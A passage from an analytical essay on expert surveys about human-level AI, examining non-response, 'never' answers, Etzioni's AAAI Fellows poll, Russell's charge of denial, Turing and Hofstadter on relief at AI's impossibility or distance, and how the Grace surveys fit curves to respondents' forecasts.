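The published means also give some evidence of which groups the 28 came from. If the same proportion of each group had ticked "never" at 90%, the combined mean would have been 2191, but the published figure is 2183. The missing answers must therefore have come disproportionately from the groups with late means, the philosophy group (2247) and the Greek group (2292), rather than from the AGI group (2130) and the most-cited researchers (2168). This evidence is weak, because blank answers could have had the same effect.

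### The 379 who did not answer

To limit non-response bias, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the most-cited researchers asking them to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but most of them did not reply.

If *k* of the 170 respondents ticked "never", the share among all 549 people invited could be as low as *k*/549, if none of the 379 who didn't respond would have ticked it, or as high as (*k* + 379)/549, if all of them would have.

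| "Never" at | Among the 170 | If no non-respondent would tick it | If every non-respondent would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 69% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 1.3% | 70% |
| 90% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 74% |

Neither extreme is believable, because many people ignore questionnaires when they are busy, and some of those invited had little connection with the topic. About 15 people on the philosophy list had come for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and some of them did not reply. The Greek researchers, who had the lowest response rate, received only messages to a mailing list, while everyone else got a personal link.

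But the true share could easily be several times the published one. If non-respondents were five times as likely as respondents to tick "never" at 50%, the share among all 549 would be 15% instead of 4%.

Dreyfus is the only non-respondent whose reasons are public. He called the questionnaire biased and wrote that any discussion of "imminent" superintelligence was misguided and showed no understanding of "the failure of all work in AI". He can't be counted among the "never" answers, because this reply, like much of his earlier criticism, is about the field's record and near future and doesn't show what he would have entered for the year 5000.

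To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy group and 17 from the most-cited researchers, and emailed them personally to press for a reply. Three replied. The paper gives only the differences between their answers and the existing averages, but the dates can be calculated from those. The two most-cited researchers gave average dates of 2015, 2025 and 2030 for the three probabilities, far earlier than their group's averages. The philosophy attendee gave 2031 for a 10% chance and roughly 2245 for a 90% chance.

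Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect HLMI later, though they conceded that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. Three people are too few for almost any judgment. Even if none of them ticked "never" at 50% and they were a random sample of non-respondents, the true share who would have ticked it could be as high as 63%. They weren't a random sample, because the other 25, who are the most likely to resemble Dreyfus, refused or ignored a second, more insistent request.

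### Superintelligence, and good or bad results

For the last two questions, everyone was asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The first was how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that. The second was about the overall long-run impact on humanity. The table gives medians for the first question and means for the second.

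| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 10% | 60% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek | 5% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited | 5% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
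| All | 10% | 75% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The abstract says that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This describes the AGI group's answers well, but among the most-cited researchers, the median probability given to superintelligence arriving that soon was no higher than 50%.

Every group thought good results were more likely than bad ones, but the margins varied widely. The most-cited researchers gave the two good outcomes a 60% chance and the two bad ones 21%. The philosophy group gave them 41% and 35%. The 31% chance of a bad result that Müller and Bostrom emphasize is an average over groups whose figures ranged from 19% to 36%.

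The AGI group, whose members wanted to build HLMI, was the most confident that it was coming soon. It also gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 24% on average. In this survey, greater optimism about feasibility went together with more extreme expectations of the results, both good and bad. The philosophy group had more doubts about progress in AI, but it also had concerns about the results.

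Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the respondents in the most-cited group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 15% or higher. The group's 21% average therefore did not come from a few very worried people among many who were not worried at all.

Three details complicate the use of these figures. The paper presents them under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", although respondents were asked about the impact of HLMI. The survey's own results page, published by PT-AI, gives different overall percentages that add up to 110%, so the paper's figures are safer to use. Ziemke also objected that respondents who didn't think HLMI could exist would have to assume that it did, which would make the answers very difficult to interpret.

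Several comments expressed views that a five-point scale could not record well. Richard Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, objected that there is no single "impact on humanity", because people differ about what is good. David Davenport thought that superior machines would probably replace humanity and that this would probably be a good thing. It is unclear which of the five outcomes he would have chosen. The comment closest to relief came from an anonymous respondent, who hoped that people would give up their "dreams of an army of robot slaves", as most gave up the idea of holidays on the moon, and that HLMI would soon stop being a research priority. That respondent wanted the research to end, which is different from being relieved that it can't succeed.

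### How later writers used the numbers

The medians became famous, mostly through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but later accounts mostly left out the "never" answers. The NZ Herald presented the combined results as the "best predictions" of the AI research community. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a report on American public opinion, compares the public's forecasts with the experts' dates for 50% and 90% probability, and AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists all three medians for each group. Neither mentions that a sixth of the respondents gave no year for 90%.

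AI Impacts' account, which draws on the book, also changes "high-level machine intelligence" to "human-level machine intelligence", the idea that Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid. It gives the most-cited researchers' medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, but those are the figures for all four groups together. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide to the book, repeats them. In the paper, the most-cited researchers' median date for a 50% chance is 2050, so the error makes them look ten years more optimistic than they were.

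An article from the blog Wait But Why, which the advertising firm Ogilvy reprinted, went further and renamed the three medians the "optimistic", "realistic" and "pessimistic" years. The "pessimistic" year, 2075, is the median for a 90% chance of HLMI. It excludes the 28 people who were most pessimistic about HLMI at that level, and a respondent who named 2075 was, if anything, very confident that HLMI would arrive.

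Anyone who quotes the 16.5% should also give the other two figures. One expert in six did tick "never", but 96% did not when asked about a 50% chance, and 99% did not when asked about a 10% chance.

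## 2014 to 2019: impossibility as an answer to warnings, and relief at it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the survey's medians famous, argued that a machine much smarter than people could do catastrophic harm while pursuing whatever goal they had given it. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates soon gave warnings too. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher. Some AI researchers thought the alarm was misplaced.

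In the days of Taube and Dreyfus, people who denied that computers could match the human mind were attacking AI research, and researchers defended it by insisting that computers could. After 2014, a researcher could instead defend the field against warnings by arguing that superintelligence was impossible, so there was no reason to fear the people trying to build it.

Researchers could also reassure the public without denying that superintelligence was possible. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a very intelligent machine might have no aims of its own. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, a problem that was far off. Both remarks are compatible with believing that people will build superintelligence one day.

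### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni (2016) attributed frightening headlines about AI largely to Bostrom's influence. He also objected that Bostrom based his predicted dates on surveys of researchers, and he responded with his own survey of eminent researchers, which AAAI sent on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016.

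The anonymous poll had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, "an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains in practically every ...", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. AI Impacts gives the share for each answer, and the number of people can be calculated from that.

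| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

A quarter is high compared with the 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, the nearest equivalent in their survey. But HLMI only had to match a typical human in most professions, whereas the Fellows were judging whether a machine would far exceed the best humans at nearly everything. Some Fellows may have doubted that being much wiser than the wisest person has a definite meaning.

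Anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible must also think superintelligence is impossible, so everyone among the 80 who held that view should have chosen "never". This means at most 20 of them held it, and possibly none did, since people who think superintelligence could be built but won't be would also choose "never".

The share of "never" among all 193 Fellows could be anywhere from 10% to 69%, depending on what the 113 who didn't reply would have chosen. The extremes are as implausible as they were for Müller and Bostrom's survey, but a Fellow who found the word "superintelligence" silly had an obvious reason not to reply.

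Fellows could add comments, and Etzioni quoted some of them, including one from an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologized to Bostrom for printing that comment, and Bostrom accepted.

### Does "more than 25 years" mean "no concern"?

Etzioni claimed in his article's subtitle that few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity. The poll had no question about threats, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out in their reply. Etzioni inferred respondents' views on threats from the dates they chose, describing 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 92.5% saw nothing to worry about, made up of the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years" and the 25% who chose "never".

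Some people who plainly fit the poll's largest category worry about AI anyway. Russell is one, and Bostrom is another, since he had written that the medians in his own survey put too little probability on late dates. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two authors reported that they expected HLMI later than AI scientists tend to, but still wanted research on its risks to begin because they thought making the outcome safe would take several decades of work and coordination. All of these people were already known for worrying, so their cases show that some people hold both views, but not how many do.

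In Müller and Bostrom's survey, more than half of the most-cited group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 15% or higher. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the survey's respondents also placed a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, and the most-cited group's median of 2050 is consistent with that. Two majorities of the same group must overlap, so at least one of these researchers held both views. The overlap is probably much larger, but the published figures don't guarantee it.

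The case for worrying early depends on how long preparation takes. If superintelligence is *T* years away and making it safe requires *L* years of work, that work must begin within *T* − *L* years. If *T* is 40 and *L* is 30, it must begin within ten years, but if *L* is 5, it can wait 35. Russell later illustrated this with an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to look for a way to stop it, because nobody could know in advance how long that would take.

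A sceptic can reply that astronomers would know what the asteroid was made of and where it was going. Nobody in 2016 knew how a superintelligence would work, so early safety research might have prepared for the wrong machine. Many researchers seem to have reasoned similarly. Slate Star Codex discusses a larger survey in which AI researchers accepted that badly chosen goals could make AI dangerous. When asked how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 41% said it was less valuable and 22% said much less valuable. About 8% said it was more valuable.

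Someone who wants a large research effort immediately, someone who would rather wait and someone who sees no danger could therefore all answer "more than 25 years". Etzioni's poll can't distinguish between them, so it didn't support his subtitle. Dafoe and Russell also overreached when they remarked that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is "inevitable". Someone who believes it will probably arrive late in the century would choose "more than 25 years" without thinking it inevitable. They were making a debating point, but people might well have quoted the figure seriously.

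They also called Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's, which is right about the dates. If half of the most-cited researchers thought HLMI wouldn't reach a 50% chance until 2050 or later, most of Etzioni's Fellows could be expected to put superintelligence more than 25 years away. But the Fellows' "never" answers can't be compared with Bostrom's results, because Müller and Bostrom asked only how likely superintelligence would be within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, assuming HLMI already existed.

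In a response dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that data should inform claims about risk. He maintained that his article had offered unique data, and on the remaining disagreements he wrote that "time will tell". That phrase suggests he didn't think superintelligence impossible, and his other statements also concern timing. He told Inverse about a contest his institute had run, with a $50,000 award, for programs that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. None of the thousands of competing teams scored above 60%. In a later magazine article, which *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarizes, he treated AGI as possible by listing developments that would warn of its approach, such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems.

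The two camps also disagreed less about what to do than their headlines suggested. Russell ended his later chapter on the debate with a joke, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) repeats, that both sceptics and believers think a few bright people should start on the preliminary work and nobody should panic or ban AI research, and that they differ only in which point they stress.

### The One Hundred Year Study and the charge of denial

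In the same month as Etzioni's article, a panel of 17 people published the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project. The project's founder, Horvitz (2016), wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that it has an endowment to last as long as the university does. The panel included Etzioni and Brooks, as well as scholars of law and economics.

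The panel's overview, which Stanford republished as AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), first dismisses the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels as fiction. It then says that AI is already improving people's health, safety and productivity, and that, unlike in the movies, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon ...".

The dispute was over the last four words. Gotcha! carried a news article in which the physicist Max Tegmark called the claim controversial and said that some AI researchers thought it too pessimistic. Russell questioned whether the report was too optimistic, but he accepted its statement that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind.

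Russell made his objection at length in *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, he accused prominent researchers of various forms of denial. Some of the remarks he collected concern only risk, such as the remark that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. But he singled out the panel's sentence as, to his knowledge, the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure for cancer.

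His argument has several steps:

1. Human-level AI has been the field's long-term goal from the start.
2. The panel gave no argument for its impossibility, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.
3. Progress at the time was unusually fast, so experience gave no reason for the change of mind either.
4. Something other than evidence must therefore explain it. Russell suspected "tribalism", an instinct to close ranks against what looked like attacks on AI.
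5. If researchers are wrong about impossibility, the claim leaves everyone unprepared. "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity."

Elsewhere he illustrated the last point with a story about a bus driver who drives at full speed toward a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first. He and Dafoe also cited Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

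Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not how often that happens. Physicists who say that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine have been right every time. The second step of Russell's argument is stronger, but it proves less than he needs. If some arrangement of atoms is smarter than a brain, superhuman intelligence is possible in principle, but people might still never find that arrangement or learn to make it.

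### What the researchers could answer

In the panel's defense, it wrote about a race of superhuman robots like those in the movies, and it qualified the claim with "probably". A person might think such a race impossible because of what films add to intelligence, such as bodies, a common purpose and a hatred of humans, but still expect a computer to match people at any intellectual task. Russell turned this into the claim that "human-level or superhuman AI is impossible", which is broader and more certain than anything the panel wrote.

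The panel's task was to look 15 years ahead, at life in a typical North American city in 2030, and its report covered subjects like home robots and traffic. The report's overview and the panel's chair, Peter Stone, both commented on how far off general-purpose AI was. The overview says that none of the approaches it considered suggested that there was "currently" a general-purpose AI. Stone later described such AI as much further from realization than specialized AI, and as still science fiction.

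The sentence also doesn't show that the field had turned against its own goal. Of the 80 Fellows who had answered Etzioni that spring, 60 expected superintelligence to arrive. Any researchers who had never believed in human-level AI hadn't changed their minds. Many people work on speech recognition or medical imaging without wanting to build a mind, just as a cancer biologist can spend a career on leukaemia treatments while doubting that there will ever be one cure for all cancers. At AI@50 in 2006, two fifths of the voters had already answered that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and J. Mark Bishop's published comments on the Müller and Bostrom questionnaire came close to the impossibility view. Such doubts are older than the warnings, so they can't have been a reaction to them.

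Researchers also had honest reasons to push back in 2016. They saw every day how brittle their programs were, while newspapers wrote about extinction. Their predecessors had lost funding and reputation after promising too much, so many researchers had learned to play down the prospects of human-level AI. The word "denial" is also easily applied to people who accept that human-level AI is possible. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long doubted that human-level AI is near, has complained that critics of current approaches get called AI sceptics or even "AI deniers", though they consider the goal very hard but not hopeless.

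This defence answers the charge that researchers in general had begun to deny their goal, for which Russell's evidence was one sentence and an unspecified number of remarks. It is weaker as a defence of the sentence itself. "On the horizon" was enough to reassure readers about 2030, but the panel added "or probably even possible", which has no time limit and for which the overview gives no reason; whatever the 17 authors intended, the addition served to comfort a nervous public.

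### Turing on hoping that machines cannot think

Alan Turing had foreseen this use of impossibility. One of the objections he answered in 1950, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." He thought that people seldom put it so openly, but that the feeling affects "most of us who think about it at all", because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He added that if humans are necessarily superior, they are in no danger of losing their position.

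Turing guessed that the feeling was strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the argument was substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

Turing (1951), in the radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, said that speakers on this topic usually offered "a grain of comfort" by claiming that a machine could never imitate some particularly human characteristic, such as writing good English or being influenced by sex appeal. He said he couldn't offer any such comfort, because he believed that no such bounds could be set. He thought many people were extremely opposed to the idea of a thinking machine only because they didn't like it.

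The BBC broadcast Turing's talk on 15 May 1951, so he was describing British lectures and articles of about that time. He gave no examples or counts. His guess about intellectuals is plausible, but it is hard to test on AI researchers, because they presumably value thinking as much as anyone and still chose careers trying to mechanize it.

The same talk illustrates a different kind of comfort. Turing remarked that hardly anyone would dispute that pigs or rats could theoretically evolve to be more intelligent than people. He said this doesn't trouble us because we have lived with them for a long time without their intelligence increasing much, and we feel that if it happens at all it will take several million years. He thought thinking machines were much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if they arrived at all.

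Relief at impossibility means being glad that human-level AI can never happen, while relief at distance means accepting that it is possible and being glad that it won't happen for a long time. There is nothing to prepare for if human-level AI is impossible, but there is still a reason to prepare if it's distant, although people who feel safe may put it off. Relief at distance is also easier to lose, because every unexpected advance can shorten the time that seems to be left.

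### Douglas Hofstadter

The best-documented case is Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whose book on minds and machines, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, won the Pulitzer Prize in 1980 and drew many people into AI. He never thought human-level AI was impossible. He reasoned that a brain is matter that obeys physical laws, so a computer can in principle simulate it. He regarded Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle as opponents because, as he understood them, they held that human-level AI was impossible.

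But Hofstadter did hope that human-level AI would be very hard to build. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which was not generally intelligent, beat the world champion in 1997. EMI, a program that wrote music in the styles of famous composers, disturbed him more. When he had an audience at the Eastman School of Music compare one of its mazurkas with a little-known one by Chopin, many of the music faculty thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

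Unusually, Hofstadter worried more about what AI's success would reveal about people than about what machines might do to them. If a simple program could write moving music, he thought, Chopin and music itself might be shallower than he had believed. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes an interview in which he said that a world with real AI would be too alien for him and that he preferred one "where computers are still very very stupid". In 2014 he told Google engineers that he was terrified. Several of them expected human-level AI within about 30 years and seemed puzzled by his distress.

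In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), Hofstadter recalled that AI had once seemed "infinitely far away". He had seen no reason why computers couldn't rival human intelligence in principle, but he expected it to take hundreds of years, so he "wasn't worried about it". Then computers became good at chess, Go, translation and finally fluent conversation, much faster than he had thought possible. Part of him now expected AI to eclipse humans in 5 years and part of him in 20. He described the change as traumatic, and said he hated it and thought about it practically all the time.

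He was relieved that human-level AI seemed far off, not that it seemed impossible. The Decoder likewise says he used to believe that machines would not become much smarter than humans "any time soon". But his view was easy to mistake for a stronger one. One reader of the transcript had thought he considered the mind essentially impossible to understand, and another replied that he had merely thought it so complicated that it might as well be impossible to understand.

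Hofstadter's story also bears on Turing's suspicion that people believe what they hope. His hopes stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, he came to believe what he did not want to be true. He may have changed his mind more slowly than someone who welcomed AI would have, because he had been privately uneasy about it since at least the 1990s, when he began organizing meetings on the subject.

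Cases of relief at strict impossibility are harder to find. The respondent who came closest in Müller and Bostrom's survey only wanted the research to end. Turing's unnamed speakers and the Stanford panel offered comfort to their audiences, but that doesn't prove they needed it themselves. Nobody knows whether any of the 20 Fellows who told Etzioni "never" were pleased about it.

### How to measure relief

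None of the main surveys of AI researchers asks whether respondents would be relieved to learn that human-level AI is impossible, so the frequency of such relief is unknown, though a few questions would be enough to measure it. Later surveys compare the worries of people who believe in AGI with those of people who doubt it, but a doubter who isn't worried may be relieved, disappointed or indifferent.

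| Question | Answers offered |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that people could ever build, by any method, a machine that can do roughly what a human mind can do? | 0% to 100% |
| Suppose you learned for certain that this is impossible. How would you feel? | Very relieved, somewhat relieved, indifferent, somewhat disappointed, very disappointed, or both relieved and disappointed |
| Suppose you learned instead that it is possible but will take another 200 years. How would you feel? | The same |
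| What is the main reason for your feelings? | Danger, jobs, what it would mean for human uniqueness, lost benefits, or something else |

Everyone should answer all four questions, even people who are sure human-level AI is coming. Otherwise the pollster would learn how disbelievers feel without knowing whether believers would feel the same. A random half of respondents should get the questions about feelings before the one about likelihood, to check whether thinking about relief changes their estimates.

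The second and third questions separate the two kinds of relief. Someone who fears for their children might welcome a 200-year delay nearly as much as impossibility. Someone who fears for humanity would find the delay less of a relief. Someone who wants the human mind to be more than a mechanism would find almost no relief in it, because if such a machine is possible at all, the mind is not more than a mechanism. Hofstadter, who accepted that the mind is a mechanism but wanted it to be a deep one, might have welcomed the delay as a sign of depth.

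If the pollster found that people who call human-level AI impossible are also the most likely to find its impossibility a relief, that would fit Turing's suspicion that the hope produces the belief. It would also fit the reverse, since people often come to prefer what they think is true. An experiment could help to tell these apart. If researchers who had just read about the dangers of human-level AI rated it less possible than researchers who had just read about its benefits, something in the reading must have caused the difference, and a wish to avoid the danger would be a plausible explanation.

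### Comfort and evidence

If some people call human-level AI impossible because the thought comforts them, their opinion is less informative, but it could still be true.

An invented example shows the difference. Before asking anybody, you give a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible. You then consult a careful researcher who would call it impossible 80% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. If this researcher says "impossible", your 10% should rise to

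0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

Now consult someone who needs comfort and would say "impossible" 80% of the time whatever the truth. The same formula gives

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 10%.

The second person's answer gives you no reason to raise or lower your 10% estimate that human-level AI is impossible. You would be lowering it if you concluded that human-level AI must be possible because the people who deny it are afraid of it. If the comforted person offers an argument, as Dreyfus did, it is as good or bad as it would be coming from anyone else.

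People have motives to believe in human-level AI too. Researchers trying to build it, and the companies that pay them, need it to be possible or their work will fail. Others hope it will cure diseases. Even those who fear it may have a stake, because a person who has devoted a career to preventing a catastrophe has some motive to believe it could happen. The formula applies to all of them in the same way, so an enthusiast who would say "possible" under any circumstances adds nothing to the evidence.

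Both sides in the dispute of 2014 to 2019 put much effort into explaining each other's motives. Etzioni traced the fear of killer robots to "fearful minds" that fill in what they don't know, and compared it to the weavers' fear of mechanical looms. Russell rightly called this an ad hominem argument, but then attributed his opponents' position to tribalism. He had at least looked for their reasons first and found none in the panel's report. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy went further. He classified the kinds of doubt about AI risk, compared them with other forms of scientific scepticism, and proposed ways to reduce such doubt among AI researchers. It makes sense to look for the causes of disagreement and ways to remedy it only after the doubters' arguments have failed. The surveys up to 2016 had recorded barely any arguments for the claim that human-level AI is impossible, because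 their questions were mostly about dates.

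## 2016 to 2023: asking thousands of researchers for dates

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest edition has answers from 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' report on it, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

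Forecasts were already moving toward earlier dates in 2023, when the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance fell from 2060 to 2047. Each date averages the forecasts of people who disagree enormously. A fair number of respondents could think HLMI impossible without changing the average by more than a few years.

### Whom the surveys reached

Müller and Bostrom had found most of their respondents through particular meetings, and Etzioni had polled a society's Fellows. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so Grace and her colleagues instead collected author names from one year's papers at the top conferences and wrote to each author individually.

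*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 people who had published at two machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. Of these, 352 replied (21%). In 2022 the organizers wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 replied (15%).

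This method prevents the organizers from favoring people they know, and it reaches many researchers who have no special interest in human-level AI. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Respondents also tended to be new to the field. The median respondent to the 2016 survey was six years into their career, so few of them can have had personal memories of the disappointments that made older researchers wary of predictions.

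The list still covers only people who publish AI research. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Philosophers and neuroscientists who think the whole project is confused rarely publish at machine learning conferences. But an image recognition researcher who thinks a machine can never match a human mind would have received an invitation like everyone else.

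The organizers tried not to let opinions influence who replied. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They first offered $50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another, and when the paid group replied much more often, they offered the money to everybody. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace also tried several logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no pattern in the response rates, which suggests that few people decided whether to reply based on who was asking.

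In 2023 people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invited person. Neither the number of citations nor the time spent in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI dates, so these imbalances probably had little effect on the forecast. Whether people who think HLMI impossible were less likely to reply is unknown, because non-respondents' views on that can't be looked up on their web pages.

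In 2024 Grace added a link where people could quickly explain why they were not taking part. She had written to tens of thousands of researchers, and twelve used the link. Two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

### From three answers to one curve

The questionnaire assigns questions to respondents at random. In 2023 some were asked about HLMI, which gave 1,714 usable answers, and others about FAOL, which gave 774. The HLMI definition excluded any task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of the two formats, fixed probabilities or fixed years, for the whole survey.

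The fixed years were 10, 20 and 50 years away for most milestones, but 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. The 40 was a mistake in an early edition, and the organizers kept it so that the results would stay comparable. Half of the people asked about HLMI therefore couldn't give an estimate for any date more than 40 years away.

The organizers turn three answers into a probability for every year by fitting a cumulative gamma distribution, a curve that rises from 0% and levels off toward 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, a shape *k* and a scale *θ* that stretches it along the time axis. A program tries different values and keeps those that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

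Suppose a respondent in 2023 says there is a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30 and a 90% chance within 70. A curve with *k* = 2 and *θ* = 18 comes very close. For *k* = 2 the chance of HLMI within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ).

For *t* = 30, t/θ is 1.667 and e^(−1.667) is 0.189, so the chance is 1 − 2.667 × 0.189, or about 50%.

| Years from 2023 | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
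|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.7% |
| 20 | | 30.5% |
| 30 | 50% | 49.6% |
| 50 | | 76.5% |
| 70 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 100 | | 97.5% |

The respondent never mentioned 20, 50 or 100 years. The values for those years come from the choice of a gamma curve, and another family of curves through the same three points would give slightly different ones. The choice matters most beyond the respondent's last answer. This person was 90% confident of HLMI within 70 years and may have assigned the other 10% to it never happening, but the curve rises to 97.5% after 100 years and almost 100% after 200.

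The aggregate forecast for any year is the mean of all the respondents' curves in that year. If we add a second respondent, whose curve has the same shape but reaches 50% after 10 years, and a third who answers "never" to everything, the three curves after 32 years are at 53%, 97% and 0%, and their mean is 50%. The headline would be that experts expect HLMI by 2055, with no sign that a third of this group thinks it will never arrive.

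The third respondent would have a visible effect later in the forecast. The mean of the three curves can't rise above 67% until the disbeliever's curve starts to rise, which takes millions of years, so the group would have no plausible 90% date. But the abstract of the 2023 paper, like most accounts of it, gives the dates for 10% and 50%, where a minority of disbelievers makes the least difference.

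### What becomes of a sceptic's answers

In the 2023 survey, the organizers replaced "never" with 100 million years. If a respondent typed "never" three times, their curve reaches 50% only after that long. It is practically zero throughout this century, which represents the respondent's belief well enough for a forecast of that period. Grace and colleagues found that the exact number they substituted made no difference to their results.

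The method handles partial doubters worse. Suppose the respondent above instead writes "never" beside 90%, because they think there is a one in five chance that HLMI will never exist. Their points are now 10% at 10 years, 50% at 30 years and 90% at 100 million years. No gamma curve can pass through all three. If the program minimizes squared errors in the way the 2016 survey paper describes, the best fit passes through the first two points and misses the third by 10 percentage points. That curve reaches 90% after roughly 68 years and continues toward 100%. Someone who denied that HLMI would ever become 90% likely therefore gets almost the same curve as someone who expected it to be 90% likely by 2093.

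This also helps explain why replacing 100 million with another huge number changes nothing. Any curve that fits the first two answers reaches 100% long before either date.

The other format has a similar problem when people write 0% for all three dates. A curve that stays flat for 40 years fits these zeros equally well whether it reaches 50% after 100 years or 100,000, so the answers can't determine the curve's shape after 2063.

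The 2023 survey may have excluded some sceptical answers. The organizers removed 568 answers because they were incomplete and 95 because they contained no numeric year and were not a version of "never" or "infinity". If a respondent gave a year for 10% and left the other two boxes empty to mean that the chance would never get that high, that answer would be among the 568. Together, the excluded answers make up less than 4% of the 17,793 answers about dates, which cover HLMI, FAOL, occupations and individual tasks, so they can't include a large number of sceptical answers about HLMI unless the exclusions were concentrated in that question.

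People who thought HLMI impossible could also have quit the survey. The only question respondents could not skip was the one about good and bad outcomes, so anyone who refused to assume HLMI was possible had to stop there. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, and another 128 answered something but did not finish. Together they made up 19% of everyone who opened it. People abandon online forms for many reasons, so the share who left because they rejected the assumption must be much smaller.

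The paper's account of data cleaning gives the number of answers that the organizers threw out, but not the number of typed "never" answers that they kept and converted. It also doesn't give the share of respondents who put the chance of HLMI at or near 0% for the most distant year on the form. The organizers have put the anonymized data online, so anyone could count both from the spreadsheet.

The published forecast only loosely limits how many respondents could have ruled out HLMI. If a share *s* of respondents gave it zero probability at every date, the mean can't exceed 1 − *s*. The 2023 mean reached 50% in 2047, so at most half of the respondents could have ruled out HLMI arriving by then, and fewer if the others were less than certain that it would.

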